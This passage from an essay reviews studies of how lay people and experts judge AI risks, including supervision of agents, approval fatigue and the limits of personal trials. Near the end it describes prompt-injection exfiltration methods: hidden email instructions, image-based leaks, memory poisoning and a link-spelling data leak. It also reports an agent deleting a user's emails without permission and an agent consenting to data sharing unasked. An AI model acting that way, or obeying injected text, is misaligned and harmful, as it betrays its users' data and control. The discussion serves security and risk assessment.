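*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared the views of 119 academic AI experts with those of 1,100 members of the German public, after careless responses had been removed from the public sample. Each person rated 15 of 71 statements about what AI will do within ten years, judging how likely each development was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad overall. On a scale from −100 to +100, the public rated the developments as riskier than the experts did (an average of 35, compared with 19) and less useful (−5, compared with 15).

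These averages hide a lot of variety, as a few of the statements show:

| Within ten years, AI … | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Risk: experts | Risk: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 31 | 42 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 | 44 | 57 |
| leads to personal loneliness | −22 | 26 | 18 | 40 |
| independently writes scientific articles | 19 | 44 | 42 | 34 |
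| knows everything about me | 35 | 44 | 74 | 61 |
| divides society | 44 | 42 | 58 | 47 |

The public expected loneliness and loss of control much more than the experts did, but the experts saw more risk in an AI that knows everything about them. That is one of the main risks of agents, because an agent with access to someone's email, calendar and bank account could come close to knowing everything about that person.

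Brauner and colleagues also calculated how strongly people's ratings of risk and usefulness went with their overall verdicts. Usefulness counted about three times as much as risk among experts and about twice as much among the public. This might suggest that the public disliked AI more because it cared more about risk, but the researchers' own equations point elsewhere. On a scale from −1 to +1, the equation for the public is:

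overall value = −0.036 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × usefulness

The equation gives −0.20 for the public's average ratings (0.347 for risk and −0.052 for usefulness), which matches the public's actual verdict. For the experts' average ratings (0.193 and 0.153), it gives almost exactly 0, slightly more favourable than their actual verdict of −0.04. The public was more negative because it saw more risk and less use in these developments. The difference in how the two groups weighted risk and usefulness explains almost none of the gap.

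The public may still have been right about its own risks, because experts and lay people were each rating the risk to themselves, and their lives differ. For the statement that AI "threatens my professional future", the public's average risk rating was 15 and the experts' was −13. Both ratings could be correct if the first came from a call centre worker and the second from an AI researcher.

Judgments of likelihood, by contrast, can be checked against what happens, but the ten years they cover aren't over. Most of the data came from early 2023, according to *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026). So far the public has done well on at least one statement. It was more confident than the experts that AI would write scientific articles independently, and by autumn 2026 AI systems were proving some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics.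 The public also leaned towards expecting AI to become more intelligent than humans, while the experts leaned slightly towards expecting it not to.

Both groups answered quickly. The typical lay participant spent less than eight seconds on each rating, so the results are closer to first reactions than to considered forecasts. The experts had also not shown that they could make such forecasts accurately. Half of them had five years or less of experience with AI, and 11 of the 119 reported only basic knowledge.

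In a larger American comparison, experts were much more likely than the public to expect AI to benefit them personally. In the second half of 2024, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues surveyed 5,410 adults and 1,013 people who had written papers for or presented at AI conferences for the Pew Research Center report *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Among the experts, 76% expected AI to benefit them and 15% expected it to harm them, compared with 24% and 43% of the public. 56% of the experts also expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public.

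The experts may be right that AI will be good for them, since they make their living from it, but their optimism doesn't show that it will be good for everyone else. McClain and colleagues found that 60% of the experts at universities had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those who worked for companies. Employees may find it harder to see the faults of a company that pays them. But people who trust AI companies may also be more willing to join them, and staff may know about safeguards that outsiders can't see. The figures are consistent with all three explanations.

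The experts didn't agree with each other either. Among them, 63% of the men expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, but only 36% of the women did. Both groups work on AI, so a lack of technical knowledge probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

The public and the experts hardly differed on several risks of chatbots. Among the public, 66% were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, compared with 70% of the experts, and 55% of each group were highly concerned about biased decisions. Most people in both groups worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. The experts were sometimes more pessimistic than the public. For example, 62% of the experts expected AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public.

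The public was more concerned than the experts about AI weakening the connections between people (57% compared with 37%). This is the worry most relevant to companion bots, and it is hard to call it a mistake, because most of the experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel later expressed a similar worry.

Lay people seem able to worry about more than one AI risk at a time, despite the criticism that dramatic stories about AI destroying humanity distract them from harms that are already happening. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Some participants read headlines about catastrophic risks, and others read about AI's present effects or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe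 but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them much more in any case. The experiments don't show whether either level of worry was justified.

### Failures that people overlook

These surveys measured worry and expectations. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing knowledge in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*. In August 2025 they gave each of 960 American adults one of 24 short stories about an imaginary chatbot called Waso. About half read only what the user wanted, such as a recipe for a friend with a nut allergy, and had to suggest what could go wrong. The others also read what did go wrong, such as the recipe including a cereal with nuts, and judged how likely something similar was in real life.

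People who had to think of a failure themselves mostly thought of bad answers. About 28% mentioned unsatisfactory output and about 27% mentioned invented information. They rarely mentioned people using the chatbot maliciously, developers collecting data improperly, or companies failing to explain what their product couldn't do. Users can notice a bad answer, but these other failures happen before the chatbot reaches them or while someone else is using it.

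This is some of the better evidence for premise 2, and it fits the case of the Meta employee who didn't realise that Muse could read her notifications. However, someone may know about a failure and not think of it during a short survey. Li and colleagues acknowledge that most of their stories put the participant in the role of the user, which may have discouraged people from thinking about malicious users. They also left out prompt injection, in which someone manipulates a bot with hostile text, because it overlapped with other types of failure, so we can learn little from their results about how many people have heard of it. 93% of the participants already used generative AI, and people with less experience may overlook different things.

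Participants did better at working out what a failure would lead to. Like the farmers, they knew the setting where the harm would happen. In one story, Waso told someone preparing a trivia quiz that no African country's name starts with K, and participants expected people to pick up false beliefs. In the allergy story, they expected bodily injury. Li and colleagues classed both as the same kind of failure, but participants saw that it was much more serious in a kitchen. One said they had asked AI for recipes before but wouldn't for a guest with an allergy.

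They also tended to rate physical harm as less likely than other kinds of harm. They are probably right, since physical harm is the least common kind even in publicly reported incidents, which lean towards serious cases.

### Objections that a lower failure rate won't answer

Some people would reject certain uses of AI even if the AI worked perfectly. *Why (Not) Use AI?* (Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues, 2025) asked 197 lay people whether developers should build particular systems and why. About half considered AI in five jobs, and the rest considered five uses in personal health. Of those asked about jobs, 83% approved of an AI IT support specialist, but only 38% approved of an AI teacher for young children. Opinion on an AI lawyer was almost evenly split.

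The researchers sorted participants' reasons into those about costs and benefits and those that treat an action as right or wrong in itself. Participants mentioned costs and benefits in 91% of answers about IT support. They appealed to a rule or value in 30% of answers about the AI teacher, and such reasons were generally associated with rejecting a system. One participant wrote that it is immoral for AI to try to sell people things, an objection that making the sales bot more reliable would not address.

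Other people's objections did depend on how well the system works. When Mun and colleagues asked what would change people's minds, 53% of the answers about personal health uses concerned the system's abilities, such as how often a medical adviser would miss a diagnosis. These people have decided what they would accept, but they still need somebody else to tell them the failure rate. The second premise is strongest for this part of the decision.

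Participants who used generative AI more often were more likely to approve of the systems, but those who knew more about AI ethics were less likely to. If ignorance explained most of the opposition to AI, both groups should have been more favourable than average.

### What people conclude after hearing evidence

People may answer a question differently after a few hours of learning and discussion than they would in a quick survey. In March 2026, about 180 people came to a talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argues that advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, and then took questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares (2026) report how 89 of the attendees answered the same questions before and after the event in *Views on AI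 Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median rose from the range around 50% to the one around 70%, but this overstates the change because participants could only choose between ranges. The average rose by only about 6 points. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same. Among the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. These newcomers also became more confident, although they had heard from only one invited speaker. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate.

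Before Soares spoke, 93% of the audience agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a 2023 American poll. Attitudes may have changed since that poll, but people who choose to attend such a talk are also likely to be worried already. Finding out what the public thinks after hearing evidence requires choosing participants differently.

Citizens' juries and deliberative polls are two ways to find out what lay people think after they have learned about a subject. For a citizens' jury, organisers recruit a small group that resembles the population, and its members spend several days questioning witnesses before giving their view. A deliberative poll uses a larger sample, often hundreds of people, who answer a survey, discuss the subject in small groups, question experts with different views, and then answer the survey again.

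In 2019, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, and a health research centre in Manchester held two five-day juries of 18 people each. The jurors considered AI for diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, selecting job applicants and making decisions in criminal justice. They had to decide how much accuracy they would give up for a system that could explain its decisions. In the two medical cases they preferred accuracy. For jobs and criminal justice, they thought an explanation was at least as important, since a rejected applicant needs a reason to challenge the decision. The regulator drew on the juries in its 2020 guidance for organisations, published with the Alan Turing Institute. The jurors had learned how the systems worked, but their answers depended on values, and software engineers have no special authority on those.

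In October 2023, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed chatbots online in a deliberative poll run by Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Afterwards, most participants thought it was acceptable for chatbots to use people's past conversations to improve their answers, and to behave like humans, as long as users were informed.

One objection to panels is that their organisers can steer them. Meta, which makes chatbots, helped to run the discussion of what chatbots may do. The Harvard talk supports this objection to some extent, because newcomers were the most likely to move towards the speaker's view, and most members of a citizens' jury are newcomers to its subject. If two juries hear the same witnesses and agree, the result probably doesn't depend on which 18 people took part, but it may still depend on the witnesses. Organisers could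 test this by giving similar groups different speakers and comparing the results.

The way a question is framed can also influence a panel's answers. The British jurors had to choose between accuracy and explanation, although a simple, explainable system is sometimes as accurate as a complicated one. The Meta poll included the condition "as long as users were informed". If a company can meet that condition with a notice that hardly anyone reads, participants may have approved something they would have rejected if the organisers had described it more fully.

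Organisers can reduce these problems by letting opponents choose some of the speakers and approve the questions, publishing everything the participants hear, and allowing participants to call their own witnesses. Some influence will remain, but advertisements and headlines about bots also influence people who never join a panel. Hoes and Gilardi found that a few headlines were enough to change how worried people were.

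Participants are also harder to steer when they can check the evidence themselves. According to Nisbet, the sheep farmers' relations with some scientists improved once farmers began to help take measurements on their own flocks and discuss what the results meant. In 1997, independent scientists asked the farmers and other interested groups about alternatives to the restrictions. Many of the proposals failed for reasons unrelated to radiation, namely cost, damage to the landscape or harm to upland lamb's reputation as a natural product.

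More than a decade later, the Food Standards Agency reconsidered the limit, under which officials had treated any sheep above 1,000 becquerels of caesium per kilogram as unsafe. The agency estimated that people who ate the most lamb from the restricted areas received a radiation dose of at most 0.21 millisieverts a year, about a fifth of the usual reference level. Farmers, their unions, officials and radiation specialists discussed the options at a workshop in August 2010. They rejected several cheaper forms of monitoring, partly because these would have been impractical and partly because the risk to consumers was already very low. After a public consultation, the last restrictions ended on 1 June 2012.

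## What people can learn by using a bot themselves

Someone with a new bot can gather evidence first-hand, as the Cumbrian farmers did when they helped to take measurements on their own flocks. They only have to try the bot, which they can do without knowing how it works. If a few weeks of use showed people how often a bot fails, the sceptic's second premise would hardly matter, because non-technical people could soon gain the knowledge they lack.

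How much people learn from using a bot depends on which of its failures they can see. Some are obvious, as when an agent can't open a calendar or a chatbot stops halfway through a recipe. Others look like successes. For example, a chatbot can write a clear summary of a lease but leave out the clause about rent increases, and a tenant who reads only the summary has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

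Other harms happen out of the user's sight. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had to subscribe to a content creator on a web page with a misleading checkbox. The agent treated the box as a required step and agreed, without asking, to share the user's information for personalised advertising. The user would notice only that the subscription worked. People who supervised agents on manipulative pages like this one avoided more of the tricks, but supervising also narrowed their attention and took more mental effort. Harm from a companion bot may also take months to appear.

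### Why confidence grows faster than the evidence

Suppose someone thinks a bot is equally likely to be a good one that gets 1% of its answers wrong or a poor one that gets 10% wrong. They ask it 20 questions and notice no mistakes. If they would have noticed every mistake, the chance of seeing none was 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, with the good bot and 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, with the poor one, so they can be 87% sure that they have the good one. But if they notice only one mistake in five, the chances were 0.998²⁰ (96%) and 0.98²⁰ (67%), and they should be only 59% sure. They see no mistakes in either case, so they can't tell from the answers whether to be 87% or 59% sure.

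Many people don't know how many mistakes they miss. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, most of them in Germany and Switzerland, of whom 187 used chatbots. Among these users, 68% had noticed false answers and 14% weren't sure whether they had received any. About half said that false answers had not changed their trust, while 31% had lost a lot of it. Some of those 31% had apparently never heard of the problem, even after months of use, and lost their trust when the survey showed them an example of a false answer. One of them had relied on a chatbot to summarise many texts.

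People are less likely to suspect mistakes in fluent writing. Ryser and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which people trusted fluent, well-structured answers more, whether or not they were true. People also trusted answers with references, even invented ones, until they looked the references up. Trusting fluent writing is reasonable when the writer is human, because someone who writes clearly and in detail about tax law has usually studied it. But a language model can write just as well about subjects it gets wrong.

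*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether an AI's explanations help people judge its answers. The participants, 125 high school graduates, saw eight science and mathematics problems from a very hard Indian entrance exam along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. They earned a bonus for judging correctly which answers were right. Each of five groups of 25 saw a different kind of explanation.

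| What participants saw with each answer | Correct answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 54% |
| Reasons why the answer was right | 74% | 58% |
| The model's reasoning steps | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of those steps | 66% | 51% |
| Reasons for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning steps and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, but their figures support this only in part. One-sided explanations mainly made people more willing to accept correct answers. Acceptance of wrong answers rose by 4 points, which could easily be chance, since each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers. The reasoning steps didn't raise acceptance of wrong answers at all. The researchers define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and it was highest, at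 47%, in the group that saw no explanation.

It is clearer that explanations didn't make any group good at judging the answers. No group judged more than about 60% of them correctly, and guessing would have given 50%. Anyone can ask a chatbot to argue against its own answer. The group that saw arguments for and against each answer accepted the fewest wrong answers, but it still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers, and its advantage over the group without explanations may also be due to chance.

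### Errors that looked right to programmers

Programming is convenient for measuring silent errors, because researchers can plant one and see whether anyone finds it. For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues first interviewed 12 regular AI users. Several said they checked less when they were in a hurry or after the AI had done well for a while. One remembered becoming careful again only after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

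The researchers then gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python, a programming language, six short tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had an error that made the supplied checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent error that the checks missed. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

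One task was to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example in the instructions might not reveal this, but anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would see that the total wasn't zero.

Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the finished work at 4 or 5 out of 5. They did some checking beyond what the task required in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 cases they made only general checks, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases they looked for something that could go wrong with that particular task, and 35 of these checks produced evidence of the error. In five cases, the participant had the evidence on the screen but didn't recognise it.

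More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent errors, but even advanced programmers fixed only 57%, compared with 39% for intermediate programmers and 17% for beginners. These figures are rough, because only six participants were beginners and only seven were advanced. People who often delegated work to an AI agent were not detectably better at catching its errors than people who seldom did.

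An obvious failure made participants more alert, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came straight after a visible one, but 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

Participants improved after they found out what they had missed. Halfway through, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had performed, and the share of silent errors they fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second, though some of this gain may have come from practice with the tasks. Their confidence hardly changed. The improvement fits Kahneman and Klein's condition of quick, clear feedback, but an ordinary user has nobody to point out the silent errors afterwards.

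Participants' sense of how thoroughly they had checked was a better guide to whether they had caught an error than their confidence was. Sixteen people caught one silent error and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost a point higher, out of five, on the task where they caught it. A user deciding whether to rely on a bot's work may therefore do better to consider what they checked than how sure they feel.

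The 39% isn't a general rate for silent errors, because the researchers chose the errors and the share that participants fixed ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another. People may also check their own work more carefully than a laboratory exercise.

### Learning to supervise, or to stop looking

First-hand use can teach people which actions they want to approve. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students who were new to delegating work to an agent used OpenClaw for about half an hour. The agent could access only a test email account and invented documents. After each of five tasks, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

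When the agent wrote and sent an email to a professor, trust in it averaged 3.10 and the wish to approve its actions averaged 4.65. When it identified which version of an assignment to submit, trust was higher, at 3.80, and the wish to approve was lower, at 2.40, although the researchers had considered that task more serious. This may be because a student could still open the assignment before submitting it but couldn't take back the email. Pochampally and colleagues can't be sure, since the tasks differed in other ways too.

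All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without showing it to them first, even though sending it was part of the task. One admitted telling the agent to send it. The researchers call this "delegation regret", because the students mostly thought the email was adequate but regretted letting the agent send it unseen. No expert could have told them in advance how they would feel, but they found out only after the email had gone. Half an hour of use also gave them little idea of how often the agent makes mistakes.

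Approving each action protects people only if they keep reading the requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks before every action by default, but users can have everything approved automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 did it in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work between a user's instruction and the agent stopping), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

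Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Managers often treat new employees in much the same way. But Anthropic acknowledges there could be other explanations, such as experienced users giving the agent harder tasks that need more human input. Not every interruption is a sign of careful supervision either. The most common reason was to supply missing information or corrections (32%), but the next was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, and nobody knows how many of those turns they should have stopped.

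Researchers can't distinguish supervision from complacency without knowing how many dangerous actions people let through. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that measured this with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through their work with the agent, the company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests.

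Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people review them badly. The testers also had none of their own files at stake, which may have made them careless. But they had nothing at stake at the start of a session either, so this can't easily explain why they got worse.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, which alone proves little because most requests are probably safe. But they reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Plans come up less often, and they concern what the user wants done, which the user already knows.

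Professionals report the same habit. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed people who develop software with AI agents. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 34% said they had become less careful with requests over time, and 21% approved them by default. In the full sample of 115, 73% believed they fully understood what their agents did. But almost half of the 18 people the researchers had interviewed beforehand said they understood their agents only partly or not at all, often because they could see an agent's output but not how it was produced. Experience seems to make people less careful with an agent's requests, though it may well make them better at redirecting an agent they are watching.

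### Chatbots and medical decisions

A bot that does well in tests can do much worse when ordinary people use it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 adults in the UK descriptions of everyday medical problems, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Doctors had agreed on the right answers. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use either one of three chatbots or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

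| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people without a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as those with one, and they were more likely to name a relevant condition.

Participants often told the chatbot too little and made poor use of its replies. Bean and colleagues read a sample of 30 conversations and found that in 16 the participant began with only part of the relevant information, despite having the full description in front of them. The chatbots still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but many participants left it out of their final answer. On average, a chatbot suggested 2.2 conditions, of which about a third were right, and participants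 were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones.

Two people sent a chatbot very similar messages describing the symptoms of bleeding around the brain. It told one to seek emergency care, which was right, and the other to lie down in a dark room. Each saw only one answer, and neither could have known that slightly different wording would produce the opposite advice.

The researchers collected these data in 2024, and today's models are far more capable. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better in medical tests but thought it unclear whether people would get better results from them. They also found that exam questions and conversations with simulated patients poorly predicted how real people would do. This is a reason for people to try a bot themselves, because they can test how it works with their own way of asking. But participants who chose the wrong level of care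 would have learned of the mistake only from someone who knew the right answer.

### Tests that need no technical skill

People can check a bot's answers most easily by asking about a subject they know well. A beekeeper can ask about a disease they have treated, and a parish treasurer about the rules for the accounts they keep. The best questions are detailed ones that a beginner would get wrong. In the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, people judged the AI correctly without any explanation 80% of the time when they said they knew the answer to a problem, compared with 47% when they said they couldn't solve it. Testing a bot this way also shows people how convincing a wrong answer can look, which is useful to know when they ask about subjects where they couldn't spot one.

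The result may be too favourable to the bot, though, because people who know a subject also ask better questions about it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code. Users who seemed to be novices at the subject of the task had verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge. Knowing how to program mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. A language model made these ratings from the conversations. It based its rating of users' knowledge partly on whether they corrected the agent, so that rating may depend on how well the session went. Even so, a bot that is good on bees may not be as good on a rash the beekeeper can't describe properly.

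People can check a bot's answers on unfamiliar subjects against an official source, such as a tax authority's website or the leaflet that comes with a medicine. This works best when a question has one right answer, as with a deadline, a fee or a maximum dose. They need to open the source and read it, since a reference in the answer may be invented or may contradict what the bot wrote. Air Canada's chatbot, for example, linked to the policy it had misstated. Even if every statement matches the source, the bot may have left out an important exception. Many questions, including most of what people ask a companion bot, also have no official answer.

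Rephrasing a question in a new conversation can show whether the answer depends on the wording. Either of the two people with symptoms of a brain bleed might have discovered the problem this way. If two answers conflict, at least one is wrong and the user knows to look elsewhere, but both may be wrong even if they agree. Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient ten times for each of 30 combinations of a scenario and a chatbot. In 26 of these, the simulated patient chose the right level of care every time or the wrong one every time. Overall accuracy was 57%, so the patient must have chosen wrong all ten times in at least ten of the combinations. Asking a different bot helps only partly, because it may run on the same model.

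It is safest to first try an agent where its mistakes can be undone. A person can connect it to a spare email account, let it write drafts but not send them, or give it a prepaid card with a small balance. They will learn more if they include a case that is easy to get wrong and that they know the answer to, as the best checks in the programming experiment did. Someone who wants help with a household budget could include a purchase they returned for a full refund and check whether the bot gets the total right.

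Such a trial is good at revealing clumsiness and unwanted initiative. It is much less useful for detecting rare failures. By the rule of three, even 30 tasks without a failure rule out only failure rates above about one in ten. The trial is also a poor test of the agent's vulnerability to attacks, because a new email account receives few messages from strangers and contains nothing worth stealing. People also can't find out how carefully they will read the agent's requests after the first few hundred. The trial should use invented documents, as the students' did, because nobody can undo a leak of real ones.

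## Deciding when the odds are unknown

An agent's owner can often work out beforehand whether it could leak their letters, even though a trial can't show how often it will. An agent that can't open the letters can't leak them, however many people attack it. The sceptic's first premise is that assessing a risk requires knowledge, either one's own or an expert's. How much knowledge depends on the decision, and someone who can keep the possible loss small needs to know much less about how likely it is.

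### Three properties that make theft possible

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warned users never to let one agent combine access to private data, exposure to strangers' content and a way to communicate outside. A thief who attacks through the agent needs all three, because the strangers' content carries the thief's instructions, the private data is what the thief wants, and the outside connection sends it to the thief.

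In Willison's example of a prompt injection, an email contains instructions for the assistant to forward its owner's password reset messages to a stranger and then delete them from the inbox. An assistant that can read, send and delete email can do all of this, and the owner might not notice.

Outside communication is the hardest of the three to recognise. Willison's blog collection *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* includes the case of Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could send email to its user's own inbox without approval. The messages could include images stored on an attacker's server. When the user opened such a message, the request for the image could send the attacker links to the user's private files. A lay person can't be expected to think of this, so it is safer to assume that an agent can communicate outside unless its maker clearly states otherwise.

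Memory makes the check harder to apply. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) treats lasting memory as a fourth factor. An attacker can hide an instruction in a forwarded "Good morning" message, and an agent that remembers it may act on it a week later. So if an owner lets an agent read strangers' messages on Monday, then blocks those messages and gives it bank records on Friday, the agent may still remember a stranger's instruction when it reads the records.

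Meta gave developers a similar rule less than a year before it released Muse. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have at most two of the three properties in one session, unless a person approves its actions or there is another reliable check. Meta's version of the third property also includes actions that change something, such as a payment. The developers of an imaginary Email-Bot could let it read only messages from trusted senders, keep it away from real private data, or let it send new email only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Checking drafts preserves most of the benefit, but it works only if people keep reading the drafts, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

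The three-part check doesn't measure how often attacks succeed. Companies sell filters that supposedly stop 95% of attacks, which Willison considers a failing grade in security. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 20 different messages would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰).

Some agents now resist attacks much better than that. Willison discusses a test of Claude Code, commissioned by Anthropic, in which all 720 attacks failed. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three would rule out success rates above about 0.4%. But they covered only 72 scenarios, and if attempts within a scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the limit is closer to 4%. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and he described a malicious software package that he doubted the safeguards could stop.

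### Undoing, paying and noticing

An agent can also do damage without an attacker, and Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes. It helps to ask whether anyone could undo the action, who would bear the loss, and who would notice.

Summer Yue's accident with OpenClaw shows how hard it can be to stop an agent. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, she had come to trust the agent after it worked well on a test inbox for weeks. She had told it to confirm before acting, but on her real inbox it started deleting without asking. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records Yue's explanation that the agent had lost her instruction during "context compaction", in which software shortens a long session so that the model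 can continue. It describes an attempt to delete emails, while OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that hundreds were lost. An instruction in a conversation is a weak safeguard because the agent can lose it. If Yue had been able to withhold permission to delete, her emails would have been safe even after the instruction was lost.

People can accept a loss more easily if someone else will refund it, but users of agents can't count on a refund. The UK government's *Modernising payment services regulation consultation* asks whether the rules on consent and liability need updating for payments by agents. The law firm Pinsent Masons gives the example of a user who allows an agent to spend £100 a month. The user hasn't approved any particular purchase, so it is unclear which purchases would count as unauthorised. It is also unclear whether the user,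 the AI's developer, the payment company or the merchant would pay for a mistake. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2026), a payment may remain legally authorised even if a fraudster deceived the agent into making it.

Until the law is clearer, owners would do well to assume they will bear the loss themselves. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) advises payment companies to turn a customer's consent into limits the system can apply, such as a maximum amount, a list of approved payees and a reliable way to stop the agent. Customers can look for these limits before they connect a bank card.

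Some losses are very hard to notice. Willison describes how Ayush Paul tricked Claude into revealing a user's name, home city and employer. Paul's website instructed the chatbot to find the user's profile by following links one letter at a time, so the links it chose spelled out these details. The site showed the instructions only to Claude, so a person who checked the page would have seen nothing suspicious. Anthropic has since fixed this flaw. A bank can alert customers to every payment, so they may spot a wrong purchase the same day, but a leak like this one sets off no alert.

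### The break-even probability

Suppose an agent that handles email and pays bills is worth £40 a month to its owner, and the worst failure the owner can foresee would cost £4,000. (These figures are invented.) If the probability of that failure is p each month, the owner's expected gain is £40 − p × £4,000. The gain is zero when

p = £40 / £4,000 = 1%

This is the break-even probability, the likelihood of harm at which a bot's expected loss equals its benefit. The owner only has to judge whether p is above or below 1%, not estimate it exactly. Someone who couldn't afford to lose £4,000 should set a lower threshold.

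Even this is hard to judge from experience. By the rule of three, ruling out failure rates above 1% a month with 95% confidence takes about 300 months without a failure. That is 25 years, and no agent will stay the same for that long.

Now suppose the owner removes the agent's access to payments, which reduces the worst loss to £400. If the agent is still worth £40 a month, the break-even probability rises to 10%, and about 30 clean months are enough to support it. If B is the monthly benefit and L is the loss, the number of clean months needed is

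n ≈ 3 / (B/L) = 3L/B

so reducing the loss to a tenth also reduces the necessary record to a tenth. The owner can remove a permission in a minute but has no way to hurry a record of past use. Limiting the loss is much easier than learning the odds.

Thirty months is still a long time to wait, and a cautious owner could go further. If other limits kept the worst loss to £40 a month, the break-even probability would be 100%. Even if the agent failed every month, the owner would be no worse off than without it, so they wouldn't need to estimate the likelihood of failure.

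Removing payment access may also remove some of the benefit. Suppose that paying bills accounts for £10 of the £40. Payment access then adds £10 a month and puts another £3,600 at risk, so its break-even probability is about 0.28% a month. Supporting a figure that low would take about 1,080 months without a failure, or 90 years. If the true probability of failure were 0.5% a month, the agent would gain its owner an average of £20 a month with payment access and £28 without it. It is therefore better to judge each permission separately, because an agent can be worth using overall even when one of its permissions is not worth granting.

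A clean record also counts only if the owner would have noticed a failure. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, the economist Charles Manski (2026) explains why collecting more data doesn't make up for missing outcomes. Suppose an owner can confirm that nothing went wrong in 95% of months but doesn't know about the other 5%. The failure rate could be anywhere from 0 to 5%, and a longer record won't narrow that range if the owner keeps missing the same share of months. The record could then never show that the failure rate is below a break-even probability of 1%, however long it got, but it could show that the rate is below one of 10%.

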